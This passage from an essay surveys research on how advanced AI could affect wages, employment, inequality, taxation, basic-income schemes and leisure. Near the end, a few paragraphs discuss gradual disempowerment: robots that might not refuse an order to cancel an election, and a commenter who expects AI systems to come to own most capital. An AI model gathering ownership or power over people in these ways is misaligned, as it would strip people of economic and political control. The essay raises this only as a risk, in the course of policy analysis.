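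Even if the estimates are right, they may not hold under full automation. With a fixed amount of capital per worker, a labour share of zero means a wage of zero, so at some point a falling share must start to reduce wages. No country in the data came close to full automation, so the data cannot show where that point is. Workers could still earn a good wage from a tiny share of output, but only if output grew faster than the share shrank.

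Average pay can also rise while some workers lose heavily. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) model an economy with three kinds of worker. As AI improves, pay falls for people it can replace, such as translators and customer service staff. Pay rises in line with GDP for those it helps but cannot replace, such as nurses, and faster than GDP for the engineers who build it. If three workers each earned £100 a day and now earn £60, £120 and £180, their average pay has risen by 20%, but the first earns 40% less.

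### Wages close to full automation

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) explain how wages could rise for years and then collapse. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines take over those that need the least first. In their model, a machine can fully replace a person in an automated task, but different tasks are poor substitutes for each other, like design and construction in the earlier housing example.

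Suppose an economy has one human worker, plus machines that can do as much work as four people. The table uses Korinek and Suh's formula, with their elasticity of 0.5 between tasks. Output and wages are measured in units of what the worker could produce alone.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.56 | 80% |
| 60% | 4 | 2.56 | 64% |
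| 70% | 4.7 | 1.99 | 42% |
| 80% | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 100% | 5 | 1 | 20% |

At first, automation lets the worker concentrate on tasks that only she can do. Her work becomes more valuable because those tasks limit how much the economy can produce. The machines provide four-fifths of the economy's capacity for work. Once they can do more than four-fifths of the tasks, their capacity is spread more thinly than hers, and the tasks that only she can do are no longer scarce. She then takes on some automated tasks too, and earns only what a machine would earn for doing them.

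Building more machines delays the collapse in wages. If the machines could do the work of 19 people, the wage would be about 7.4 at 80% automation and would not fall to 1 until 95%. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. But if machines can do everything, no amount of investment can make human work scarce again.

Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of this race. When machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows at roughly 2% a year and wages rise with it. When full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the end. When it takes five years, they collapse after about three. Based on the starting values, wages in both cases end about 64% below their initial level. In the fourth simulation, a burst of automation causes wages to collapse, but some hard tasks remain for people. Investment catches up,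 and wages start to recover after about nine years.

A limited supply of natural resources worsens the outlook for wages. If minerals or other fixed resources earn 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the slow scenario. Faster technical progress raises wages because it makes both people and machines more productive. In the table, a technology that doubled everyone's productivity would raise the final wage from 1 to 2.

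Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as judge and priest, and Korinek and Suh find that enough "nostalgic jobs" would keep wages growing. Customers might create such jobs themselves in the relational sector that Imas predicts, but they may not always prefer human work. *Creative destruction* (2026) describes an experiment in which games made entirely by AI outperformed those by amateurs and professionals, even when buyers knew that no human had been involved.

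### If AI is better at everything

Some people argue that humans will keep their jobs even if AI surpasses them at every task. They rely on comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo developed to explain trade between countries. A country can gain from importing something it could make more efficiently itself, because this frees its workers to make something more valuable.

Suppose an AI server can do £100 worth of drug research in an hour, or keep the books for ten shops. A bookkeeper takes an hour to do one shop's books and can't do drug research. There are few servers, and research keeps them all busy. Using a server for one shop's books would take six minutes and mean losing £10 of research. That £10 is the opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use. A shop that can hire the bookkeeper for less than £10 an hour saves money by doing so, even though the AI is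 ten times faster.

In the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin apply the idea of opportunity cost to the common comparison of people with ants. Even a vastly superior AI has other things to do with its time, so it might still find it useful to trade with people.

The bookkeeper's pay depends on computing staying scarce. Suppose companies build so many servers that the best use of one more server-hour is worth only £10. AI bookkeeping then costs £1 a shop, and no shop will pay the bookkeeper more than that. If better software also lets a server do the books for 100 shops an hour, the limit drops to 10p. The most she can earn in an hour is

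value of an hour of computing × hours of computing needed to replace an hour of her work

She has a comparative advantage in bookkeeping throughout, because she gives up no research to do it. She and the shop both gain at any price they freely agree on, but her gain is measured against refusing the work. If she would otherwise earn nothing, even 10p an hour counts as a gain. Horses can still pull carts, but few firms would now pay for their hay, and her work could likewise earn less than she needs to live on.

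Whether she can live on her wage depends on prices. If everything she buys becomes 90% cheaper, £1 an hour goes as far as £10 did. But the plot of land in the earlier household example still cost £80 a week. Forty hours at £1 would pay for only half of it, so she would need income from outside work.

### Paid by what the computing would cost

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) applies the same reasoning to a whole economy in which AI can do all work, given enough computing, which here includes the energy and machinery needed for physical jobs. In this economy, as computing keeps growing, a person's pay settles at or below the value of the computing that could replace her.

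Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality. The economy can't keep growing unless bottleneck work expands too, so AI eventually does at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. People may do all the work in some supplementary jobs, but only while they cost less than AI would. If customers value a human touch, AI may need more computing to match it, which raises the limit on human wages but doesn't remove it.

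This is also Restrepo's answer to the idea that people and AI would specialise in different work. When one trading partner is much larger than the other, the larger one may make both goods. Its costs then set the price, as the cost of AI bookkeeping did in the example.

As computing grows without limit and wages stay capped, the labour share approaches zero, though this could take a long time. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18, so the world's computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. If capacity doubled every year, matching four billion workers would take roughly 15 to 22 years, or less if AI could do their jobs with less computing than a brain uses.

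Restrepo nevertheless finds that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If some of them set up a zone without AI and worked as they used to, they would produce what they produced before, so in a competitive economy their labour must be worth at least that much outside the zone. The argument fails if the zone needs land or minerals that the AI economy also uses. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand their supply and that wages and land rents together would still rise, but a combined rise would not help a worker who owned no land.

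Restrepo's result is consistent with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse because the two compare wages with different starting points. Restrepo starts from an economy with no computing, like the first row of the second table, where the wage is 1. The wage is 1 again under full automation, so the worker has lost nothing relative to that starting point, even though she earned 2.56 in between. Today's workers already use machines that make them more productive, so Restrepo's result does not guarantee that they would keep their present wages.

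Wages could fall gradually or suddenly. If computing is the main constraint on automation, firms automate a job only when they can spare the capacity, and pay adjusts smoothly. If computing is plentiful and software is the constraint, a worker's pay can drop as soon as AI can do the last task that only people like her could do. The chip shortage of 2026 probably protects some workers a little, because it raises the cost of replacing them.

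### Employment so far

AI has had no clear effect on overall unemployment in America. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, compared workers by how exposed their occupations are to AI. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. If AI were causing mass unemployment, the rise should be much larger among the most exposed workers.

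The comparison depends on how researchers measure exposure. In July, Fortune reported that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, had warned that five competing measures give different results. Some use records of what people do with AI systems such as Claude or Microsoft Copilot, while another relies on experts' judgements of which skills AI could replace.

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, date the start of the decline in these jobs to before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A decline that began then must have had at least one cause other than ChatGPT, such as higher interest rates, and that cause could still be contributing.

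Job losses may also be easier to see than gains. The main estimates in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) suggest a loss of existing work and a smaller gain from work that appears later, but neither effect is clearly different from zero. The estimated net loss is about a third of its standard error, and it becomes a gain if every industry is weighted equally. A review from the think tank Brookings also calls the evidence inconclusive and says it is too early to claim that AI harms particular groups of workers.

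Some groups look more vulnerable than others. In the NBER volume that Agrawal and colleagues introduce, Manning and Aguirre find that many of the Americans most exposed to AI are well placed to adapt. But 7.2 million, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, are highly exposed and poorly placed to find other work.

The weak effects so far don't rule out a later collapse. In Korinek and Suh's example, the wage is the same when machines can do 50% of tasks as when they can do 60%, but it is rising at 50% and falling at 60%, so a good wage today could come before or after the peak.

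### What economists and forecasters expect

Forecasters expect little change in the next year and are much less certain about what follows. A panel surveyed by Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the jobs website, expects American unemployment to edge up from 4.29% in July 2026 to 4.38% in June 2027. On Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, the median forecast has American employment up 1% by 2027, but down 0.5% by 2030 and 4% by 2035.

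Economists are more worried about pay than about jobs. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) reports a May poll of American economists, with answers weighted by confidence. Fewer than 10% agreed that AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over the next ten years, and almost two-thirds were uncertain. But more than half thought it would reduce the earning potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers. Pay could fall without a large rise in unemployment, because people who lose well-paid jobs may find worse-paid ones.

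A larger survey from October 2025 to February 2026 asked economists how fast AI would improve and how it would affect the economy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that they gave exceptionally rapid progress by 2030 a 14% chance and expected labour force participation to stay close to its historical trend. They also expected unemployment of around 5% even in 2050, according to HRD's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*.

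The forecasts varied far more when forecasters were told to assume rapid AI progress. At the pessimistic end, the 10th percentile, fewer than 45% of American adults would be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with about 62% now. The moderate central forecasts therefore depend heavily on slower AI progress.

InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) reports that the average economist gave a 61% chance to "moderate or rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would begin to do tasks that take a skilled person days. AI agents were already close to that in software by late 2026. Economists answering now would have reason to give the faster scenarios more weight, and so to expect a larger fall in the number of people working.

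## Who would own and receive the output

Someone without a wage can live on income from property, money or services from the government, or gifts. A richer economy does not automatically give them more of any of these. Suppose ten people each earn $50,000, and robots belonging to one of them take over all the work and produce ten times as much. Average income rises to $500,000, but the owner receives the whole $5 million. The other nine get nothing unless the owner shares it or the government redistributes some of it.

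### How inequality could grow

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that wealth tends to concentrate over generations, because rich people save more of their income and earn higher returns on their savings. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel say they think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. When rich people bought more machines in the past, a shortage of workers to use them lowered what each machine earned and raised wages. If robots need no workers, extra robots stay useful and this no longer happens. Trammell and Patel expect nearly all income to go to the owners of capital eventually.

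Ownership is far less equal than income. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and about 0.9 or higher for shares in public companies. The richest 1% of households own 54% of those shares, and the poorest half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Many others have much of their wealth in a house, which does not earn more when robots improve. Small investors also have little access to young AI companies, most of which are private.

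Inequality can grow even while most people get richer. Suppose all wealth earns 20% a year. One family has $10 million and reinvests three-quarters of its income, so its wealth grows 15% a year. Another has $100,000 and reinvests half, so its wealth grows 10% a year. Over 30 years, the second family's annual spending rises from $10,000 to about $174,000, but the first family goes from being 100 times as rich as the second to about 380 times as rich. A third family that started with nothing still has nothing, which is a much more urgent problem than the gap between the other two.

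Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that the labour share falls to zero only in two extreme cases, when machines are perfect substitutes for people or when capital outgrows labour forever. The second case requires returns to stay high enough to reward saving no matter how many machines there are. A shortage of land could prevent that, and so could rapid progress, because a chip that will soon be obsolete has to earn back its price quickly. Albrecht finds it plausible that capital's share will rise a long way, perhaps to 70%, and then stop.

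An economy like that could still be very unequal. If ownership of all capital were as concentrated as Americans' ownership of public shares is now, and capital earned 70% of national income, the richest tenth would receive about 65% of national income from capital alone. The poorest half would receive 0.7% from capital and would depend on wages or transfers for the rest of their income.

Albrecht also disputes Trammell and Patel's remedy, a heavy tax on capital with higher rates on larger fortunes. If savers insist on earning 5% after tax, a 50% tax on returns means that a machine has to earn 10% before anyone will pay for it. Firms then buy fewer machines, and the workers who use them earn less. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth, but think it would be justified under full automation because little else could contain inequality. The tax can lower wages only while people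 still earn them, so both sides could be right about different periods.

### Taxes that work without wages

About three-quarters of American federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). A 30% tax on wages raises 18% of national income when labour's share of that income is 60%, but only 3% when its share is 10%.

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) recommend relying more on consumption taxes as wages shrink. With a 25% sales tax, someone who spends $100 gets $80 worth of goods and pays $20 in tax, whether the money came from a job or from dividends. If she invests the $100 until it doubles and then spends it, she gets $160 worth of goods. The tax takes a fifth either way, so it does not discourage saving. A tax on owning robots does discourage saving, because it makes building them less profitable.

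A tax on AI services can work like a sales tax if only the final customer pays it. A fee on each token from a consumer chatbot would meet that condition. If factories and laboratories also paid the fee, it would add to costs at every stage of production.

Governments can also tax scarcity rents without reducing supply, since taxing land does not reduce the amount of it. But Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources, excluding urban land, provide at most about 5% of the world's income, so a tax on that income could not support everyone. Monopoly profits are another possible source of revenue. Trammell and Patel also favour taxing large inheritances, because people seem to care less about what they leave behind than about what they can spend themselves, so the tax would discourage saving less than a tax on money they could spend.

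Jackson and Kanik find that an AI monopoly's profits would at first be too small to compensate the workers it replaces, so the government would also have to tax people whose pay AI raises, such as the engineers who build it. Later, the profits alone would be enough. If the aim is only to keep displaced workers at their old standard of living, the tax rate on the engineers can rise at first and then fall as the economy grows faster than the cost of compensation. Sharing the gains equally requires a rate that keeps rising.

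Even consumption taxes could fail if most of what machines produce is used to make more machines. When people consume half of all output, a 25% sales tax raises 10% of GDP. If AI companies reinvested 95% of output, the same tax would raise 1%. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that governments might then have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. They compare this to harvesting a growing forest, where taking more now leaves less to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often estimated at about 4%. If AI capital would otherwise grow by 20% a year, a 4% tax would still let it grow by about 16%.

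Owners could avoid such a tax by investing abroad. Trammell and Patel imagine someone with equal amounts of capital in two countries, who responds to a tax rise in one by making all new investments in the other. With returns of 5% a year, the second country would have twice as much of their capital as the first after about a decade. With returns of 100%, this would take a year at most. Governments would therefore need to agree on tax rates, but a country that refused might attract so much capital that the others could no longer put pressure on it.

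### What 10% of GDP would pay

American GDP was running at $31.1 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2025, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Sum of Pieces, Transactions* (2026). Official growth rates for the next four quarters, ending with the 5.6% annual rate in The Ritz Herald's *U.S. Economy Accelerates to 3.4% Growth in Third Quarter* (2026), bring it to about $33 trillion. With a population of about 342 million, 10% of GDP would pay each person

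$3.3 trillion / 342 million ≈ $9,650 a year

or about $800 a month. A family of four would get $38,600.

If real output grew tenfold and the population stayed the same, 10% of GDP would pay each person about $96,500 a year in today's prices. The original $9,650 would then cost 1% of GDP. Output takes about 47 years to grow tenfold at 5% a year, but less than nine years at 30%. However, the larger payment would not buy ten times as much land.

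### Ways to share it

A **universal basic income** would use tax revenue to pay everyone cash. It could start quickly and would need no test of who had lost a job to AI. Widerquist cites a study he wrote with Jack Rossbach, which puts the cost of a basic income just large enough to end official poverty in America at 2.67% of GDP. That figure makes sense only as a net cost, which leaves out money that people receive and then pay back in tax. Shared equally, 2.67% of GDP would be less than $2,600 per person, far too little to live on.

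The main danger is political. Alex Imas told Patel that people who depend on a government cheque for their basic needs are at the mercy of whoever is in power. He sees a similar problem with a negative income tax, which would guarantee a minimum income and tax people more as they earned more. A new government could abolish either policy when people had no jobs to fall back on.

Musk's **universal high income** would reach people in the same way, but the payments would be much larger. The government could fund them through taxes or, if output grew fast enough, by creating money. The name does not specify an amount, but payments of $100,000 per person would cost about $34 trillion today, slightly more than American GDP. After a tenfold rise in output, they would cost about a tenth of GDP, so the plan depends on the growth happening first. People who lost their jobs before then would need other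 support.

A **public wealth fund** would invest in companies and pay everyone a dividend. The government could buy the shares with tax revenue, or AI companies could contribute under a windfall clause, a voluntary promise to share exceptionally large profits. Korinek and Lockwood like such funds because the returns rise if AI transforms the economy and stay modest otherwise. But a fund paying out 5% a year would need about $66 trillion, twice American GDP, to give each person $9,650 annually. It would also gain less if it bought AI shares after their prices reflected the expected boom.

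Governments can also divert a fund's money to other uses. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to help balance the budget.

A government could instead give the shares to households, an idea called **universal basic capital**. Imas thinks property rights would make people less dependent on politicians. A government that seized ordinary people's shares would also alarm large shareholders, who rely on the same property rights. Choosing the shares is difficult. Patel gave the example of a portfolio full of Anthropic shares that become worthless when a robotics company takes over the market. A broad portfolio reduces this risk but leaves out companies that have not yet sold shares to the public. Some people might sell their shares and spend the money, so Trammell and Patel suggest the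 government might have to limit how fast people can spend what they own.

Semafor reports that Altman has suggested **universal basic compute**, which would give Americans a share of what AI produces. One version would reserve part of the country's computing capacity and give every household some hours on it to use or sell. Income from selling the hours would depend on the price of computing. A household with 5,000 chip-hours a year could sell them for $10,000 at $2 an hour, but for $1,000 if the price fell to 20 cents. The drop would matter little if cheap computing had made everything else cheap too, but rents might not have fallen.

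The government could provide **public services** instead of cash, using taxes or robots it owned to run clinics and schools and build homes. A family with a secure public home would not have to outbid anyone for land. But officials would decide what to provide, and they might build flats where nobody wanted to live or let the service deteriorate because families had nowhere else to go. A country could provide housing and medicine this way and give people cash for everything else, which would leave them more choice.

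### Countries that own little of the AI industry

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They have done so by importing machines and methods that made their workers more productive. Trammell and Patel expect them to catch up more slowly, or stop catching up, under full automation, because a large workforce would no longer attract investment. Each country's income per person would then depend mainly on how much capital it started with.

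Oil or minerals could help a few countries, and Gulf states are already attracting American data centres. But natural resources account for a small share of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

A country with no AI industry could still gain from cheaper imports if it had a way to pay for them. Suppose its call centres earn $5 billion a year from foreign customers, which it spends on imported medicines and machinery. If AI takes over the calls, that income disappears. Even if AI also makes the imports 90% cheaper, the country still has to earn $500 million a year by selling something else to buy the same amount.

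A government could buy shares in foreign AI companies while its country still had export income. It could also tax the AI services its residents buy from abroad, though this would raise little if the residents were poor. Foreign aid could in principle do much more. If American output grew tenfold, 1% of it would pay $3,300 a year to each of the world's poorest billion people. Trammell and Patel consider redistribution between countries even less likely than an international agreement to tax capital.

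### Whether politics would allow it

The investor Vinod Khosla said in response to Musk's forecast that money won't matter in 2036, but "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*). In a 2024 essay, Khosla had warned that a small elite could thrive while everyone else faced economic instability. He favours a universal basic income but does not predict that governments will adopt one.

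Governments might be more likely to help if a crisis were sudden. Imas told Patel that a quick rise in unemployment of two or three percentage points would become a national emergency, and that the Covid pandemic showed how fast governments can respond to one. He worries more about a slow decline. When American telephone companies automated their switchboards between 1920 and 1940, many operators found other work at lower pay. Losses like that can continue for years without prompting much political action.

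Over a longer period, people could lose the power to demand a share of the output. Governments have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and people can withdraw their cooperation by striking or rebelling. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken all these kinds of dependence at about the same time. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). A government that gets its revenue from oil has less reason to educate its people or listen to them, and one that gets its revenue from data centres might behave the same way.

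However, voting rights do not depend on having a job. Pensioners in democracies receive large transfers although most no longer work. Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because the government would no longer need to let people keep high incomes as a reward for hard work. Voters also tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. Some industry leaders say they would accept higher taxes. Jackson and Kanik quote Amodei as saying the response to AI will involve "taxes on people like me".

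The example of pensioners is only partly reassuring, because the soldiers and officials in their countries are human and can refuse an order to cancel an election, while robots might not. Trammell and Patel reply that people could keep some power by being able to cause destruction, perhaps with biological weapons. A commenter under their essay, who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, answers that such weapons would threaten people much more than they would threaten a state run by machines, and would give that state a reason to control its population more tightly. Even if the threat worked, it seems a poor foundation for democracy. The commenter also expects AI systems to end up owning most capital, because they would understand new kinds of assets better than human investors. In that case, even owning shares might not protect people for long.

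One reason for hope is that, after a tenfold rise in output, a ruling elite could give every American $9,650 a year and keep 99% of GDP for other uses. Even rulers who cared only slightly about other people might pay that much, but the low cost does not guarantee that they would. Rich countries give well under 1% of their national income in foreign aid, although they could easily afford more. People would be safer if they had votes, property and legal rights that the government could not easily take away, and they can secure these more easily while employers and governments still need them.

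Many economists agree that preparation should start early. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement announced in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised the statement. The signatories include Daron Acemoglu, Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke, according to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare*. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed.

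The signatories say that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They ask economists, governments and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer it to complement people and benefit society. They endorse no particular tax or payment, which may be why economists who disagree about AI's effects, such as Acemoglu and Brynjolfsson, could all sign.

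Steering AI towards helping workers might be only a temporary solution. Korinek and Lockwood note that it becomes ineffective once human labour has lost most of its value, and Trammell and Patel think any attempt to keep labour essential forever is hopeless. If they are right, people will eventually need an income that does not depend on their work.

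## Living without the need to work

An income from shares or from the government could replace a wage, but it would not give people anything to do. Keynes wrote that once people no longer had to struggle for a living, their permanent problem would be how to occupy their leisure. He thought a fifteen-hour week could put this problem off for a long time.

### Why the fifteen-hour week has not arrived

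According to Government Executive's *Why Americans Work So Much Despite Economist John Maynard Keynes' Prediction* (2016), the average American working week fell from 47 hours in 1930 to slightly less than 39 in 1970, and then stopped falling. In Britain, men's hours fell from about 48 a week in 1931 to 35 in 2011, according to Crafts's figures, which are averaged over the whole year and so account for holidays.

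Britain could have afforded a fifteen-hour week. If everyone had cut their hours in the same proportion as a man going from 35.4 hours to 15, and output had fallen in line with hours, the fivefold growth since 1931 would still have left output per person in 2011 at

5.15 × 15/35.4 ≈ 2.2

times its 1931 level. So the question is why people ended up with five times the output and a long week instead of twice the output and a short one.

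Pecchi and Piga collected economists' answers in *Revisiting Keynes*. One is that people found new things to want, such as foreign holidays, and advertisers encouraged them. Another is that people spend more to keep up with their neighbours. The philosopher Nick Bostrom favours this explanation in *The path to utopia* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, saying that "greed has triumphed over sloth". A third is that higher pay makes time off more expensive. Going home an hour early costs someone £10 if they earn £10 an hour, and £50 if they earn £50 an hour.

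Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* blames inequality instead, arguing that the well-off took most of the productivity gains after the 1980s. That could explain why low-paid workers still need long hours, but not why the well-off work so much. In 1974, British men with more education did 36 minutes less paid work a day than men with less education. By 2014, they did 13 minutes more. If people cut their hours whenever they could afford to, the more educated men should have cut theirs the most. They may enjoy their jobs more, or they may have to give up too much pay to take time off.

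Crafts adds that people took much of their free time in retirement. A 20-year-old man could expect less than five years of retirement in 1931 and more than sixteen in 2011, which he had to pay for by working. The share of his adult waking hours he could expect to spend in paid work fell from 38.5% to 22.8% between those years.

Crafts estimates that a man's lifetime hours outside paid work rose by 58%. They would have risen by 53% if Keynes's short working week had arrived but men had lived only as long as experts in the 1930s expected. Keynes was therefore too cautious on this measure. But men also did more housework and other unpaid work as more married women took jobs, so their leisure rose by about 42%, compared with roughly 57% in Crafts's version of Keynes's forecast.

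### Mass unemployment or a three-day week

If AI took over 40% of all working hours, 40% of workers could lose their jobs, or everyone could work three days a week instead of five. The economist Alex Tabarrok makes this comparison in Marginal Revolution's *AI, Unemployment and Work* (2026) and concludes that the difference between catastrophe and wonderland is distribution. He notes that American workers' annual hours have already fallen by about 40% since 1870, from nearly 3,000 to about 1,800, without a rise in unemployment.

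Sharing out the work is easy only if workers can do each other's jobs. If AI replaces translators but not nurses, a nurse cannot hand two days of her week to a translator with no nursing training. Cutting the week from five days to three at the same hourly wage would also reduce pay by 40%, so hourly pay would have to rise by two-thirds to keep a worker's income the same. The speed of the change matters too. The earlier fall in working hours took about 150 years, which gave people time to move into new occupations.

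Employers have little reason to shorten the week on their own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*, quotes Michael Manos, the chief technology officer of the data company Dun & Bradstreet, who said AI had cut eight hours of work to two. He did not send people home early, because he could now get "20 hours of work". Tabarrok thinks governments could create more public holidays and pay everyone an "AI dividend". He also mentions longer childhoods and retirements as ways to work less, and expects the transition to be slower than pessimists fear.

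### People who lose their jobs, and people who could leave them

The social psychologist Marie Jahoda listed five things a job provides besides money: a structure for the day, company outside the family, a purpose shared with other people, status and regular activity. Many jobs also let people develop and use a skill. In Farsight's *Why We Shouldn't Wish Work Away*, the philosopher Jean-Philippe Deranty says work also benefits everyone else by binding communities together.

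People who lose a job lose all this at once. In the early 1930s, Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where the textile factory had closed. The villagers had far more time to read but borrowed fewer library books. They had become very poor, so the study cannot show how they would have coped with free time and a good income.

The experience of retired people suggests that life without a job need not be miserable. Crafts cites a British survey from 2011–15 in which people rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. The averages at ages 65, 70 and 85 were all between 7.7 and 7.85, higher than at any younger adult age. Retirement may not be the cause, since retired people also differ from younger people in other ways.

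Lotteries are a better test of what money does, because chance decides who wins. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues followed about 200,000 Swedish lottery players in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*. Winning a million kronor (about $140,000) reduced a player's yearly earnings by about 11,000 kronor, or 5.5% of the average. The effect lasted more than ten years and came mostly from shorter hours. Winners were no more likely than other players to change employers or occupations.

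For *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, and the gain showed no sign of fading. If the standard deviation is two points on a scale from 0 to 10, that is less than a tenth of a point. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller and could not be distinguished from zero. The winners seem to have been more satisfied mainly because they worried less about money, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of how they used their time.

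Few of the winners could have stopped working anyway. Spread over 20 years at 2% interest, $100,000 provides about $6,100 a year, while the players had been earning about $35,000 on average. Only eight survey respondents had won more than $1 million.

The research organisation OpenResearch helped to run a trial that was closer to a basic income. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) reports the results. For three years, 1,000 Americans on low incomes received $1,000 a month with no conditions, and a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 when they were chosen. The larger payment raised its recipients' household income by about 40%.

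Those who got the larger payment worked one to two fewer hours a week than the comparison group, and their partners cut back by about as much. Labour market participation fell by 3.9 percentage points. The largest share of the extra time went to leisure. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. They also found no improvement in job quality, although the money might have let recipients hold out for better jobs.

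Well-being rose in the first year of the trial and then returned to the level of the comparison group. The Swedish winners' gain lasted much longer, perhaps because they could keep their money, while people in the trial knew their payments would stop.

Everyone in these studies lived in a society that still needed workers. A bored lottery winner could look for another job, and her friends were at work all day. Life might be easier if nobody worked, because friends would be free on weekdays and unemployment would carry no shame. It might also be harder for children born into such a society, who would have no careers to prepare for and, unlike today's pensioners, no decades of useful work to look back on. The studies do suggest that most people keep working when they receive a moderate amount of money, and that free time need not make people unhappy if they have an income and the approval of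 others.

### Bostrom's two utopias

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom asks what people would live for if AI went extraordinarily well. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* describes the milder of the two situations he considers, in which AI does all economically valuable work at almost no cost. People have no jobs, but their efforts still matter in private life, since they have to practise to play the cello and exercise to be fit.

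In the more radical situation, which Bostrom calls "post-instrumental", nobody needs to make an effort for any practical purpose. An AI could edit the cellist's brain to give her the skill overnight, and tiny robots could exercise her muscles while she slept. AI might even raise her children better than she does. The Independent describes this future as years or millennia away.

Bostrom thinks the loss of jobs is the easier problem. His answer is a culture of leisure that would teach people to enjoy things like art, sport, nature, food and conversation, and to develop their abilities without an employer. Hammerton (2024) finds this persuasive in *Deep Utopia*, a review of Bostrom's book. There are some historical precedents. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes a hypothetical British aristocrat who reads the paper, walks his dog, plays snooker and finishes the day with a Jane Austen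 novel. He is probably fairly happy, though he also has servants and high rank, which not everyone can have.

The post-instrumental world poses a harder problem, because most hobbies would lose their point too. Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts together. He asks whether people without such needs would turn into "contented pleasure blobs", and looks for things that could still give their lives structure.

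Bostrom starts with pleasure, which he thinks philosophers dismiss too quickly, and adds the appreciation of beauty and truth. A person could spend centuries learning to understand music better, even if a machine had composed it. Because such appreciation is passive, he also proposes "artificial purpose". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but she uses a club because the rules are part of her goal. People in a post-instrumental world could likewise decide to climb a mountain without help from machines.

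Bostrom argues that other people can give us real reasons to act, in reply to the objection that made-up goals do not. If a grandmother wants her grandson to play the piano at her birthday party, a robot pianist cannot grant her wish, however well it plays. Similarly, a family that sent robots to its religious festival would not be keeping the festival. Bostrom also expects people to notice "quiet values", such as honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape. He compares these to stars hidden by daylight, because pain and injustice now take up most of our moral attention.

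Astral Codex Ten finds some of these purposes contrived. If one person promises to be sad unless another climbs Everest, the second person has a real reason to climb it, but only because the first invented one. Playing for a team that a whole town cares about is a more natural example.

Advanced technology could take the suspense out of sport. If scientists understood genes and training perfectly, a computer could predict exactly how much a weightlifter would lift in two years, and there would be little reason to hold the contest. Bostrom briefly suggests having areas without advanced technology, where a climber who falls can die. That would bring back the suspense, but somebody would have to decide whether rescuers could enter if the climber changed her mind.

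### Danaher's case for games

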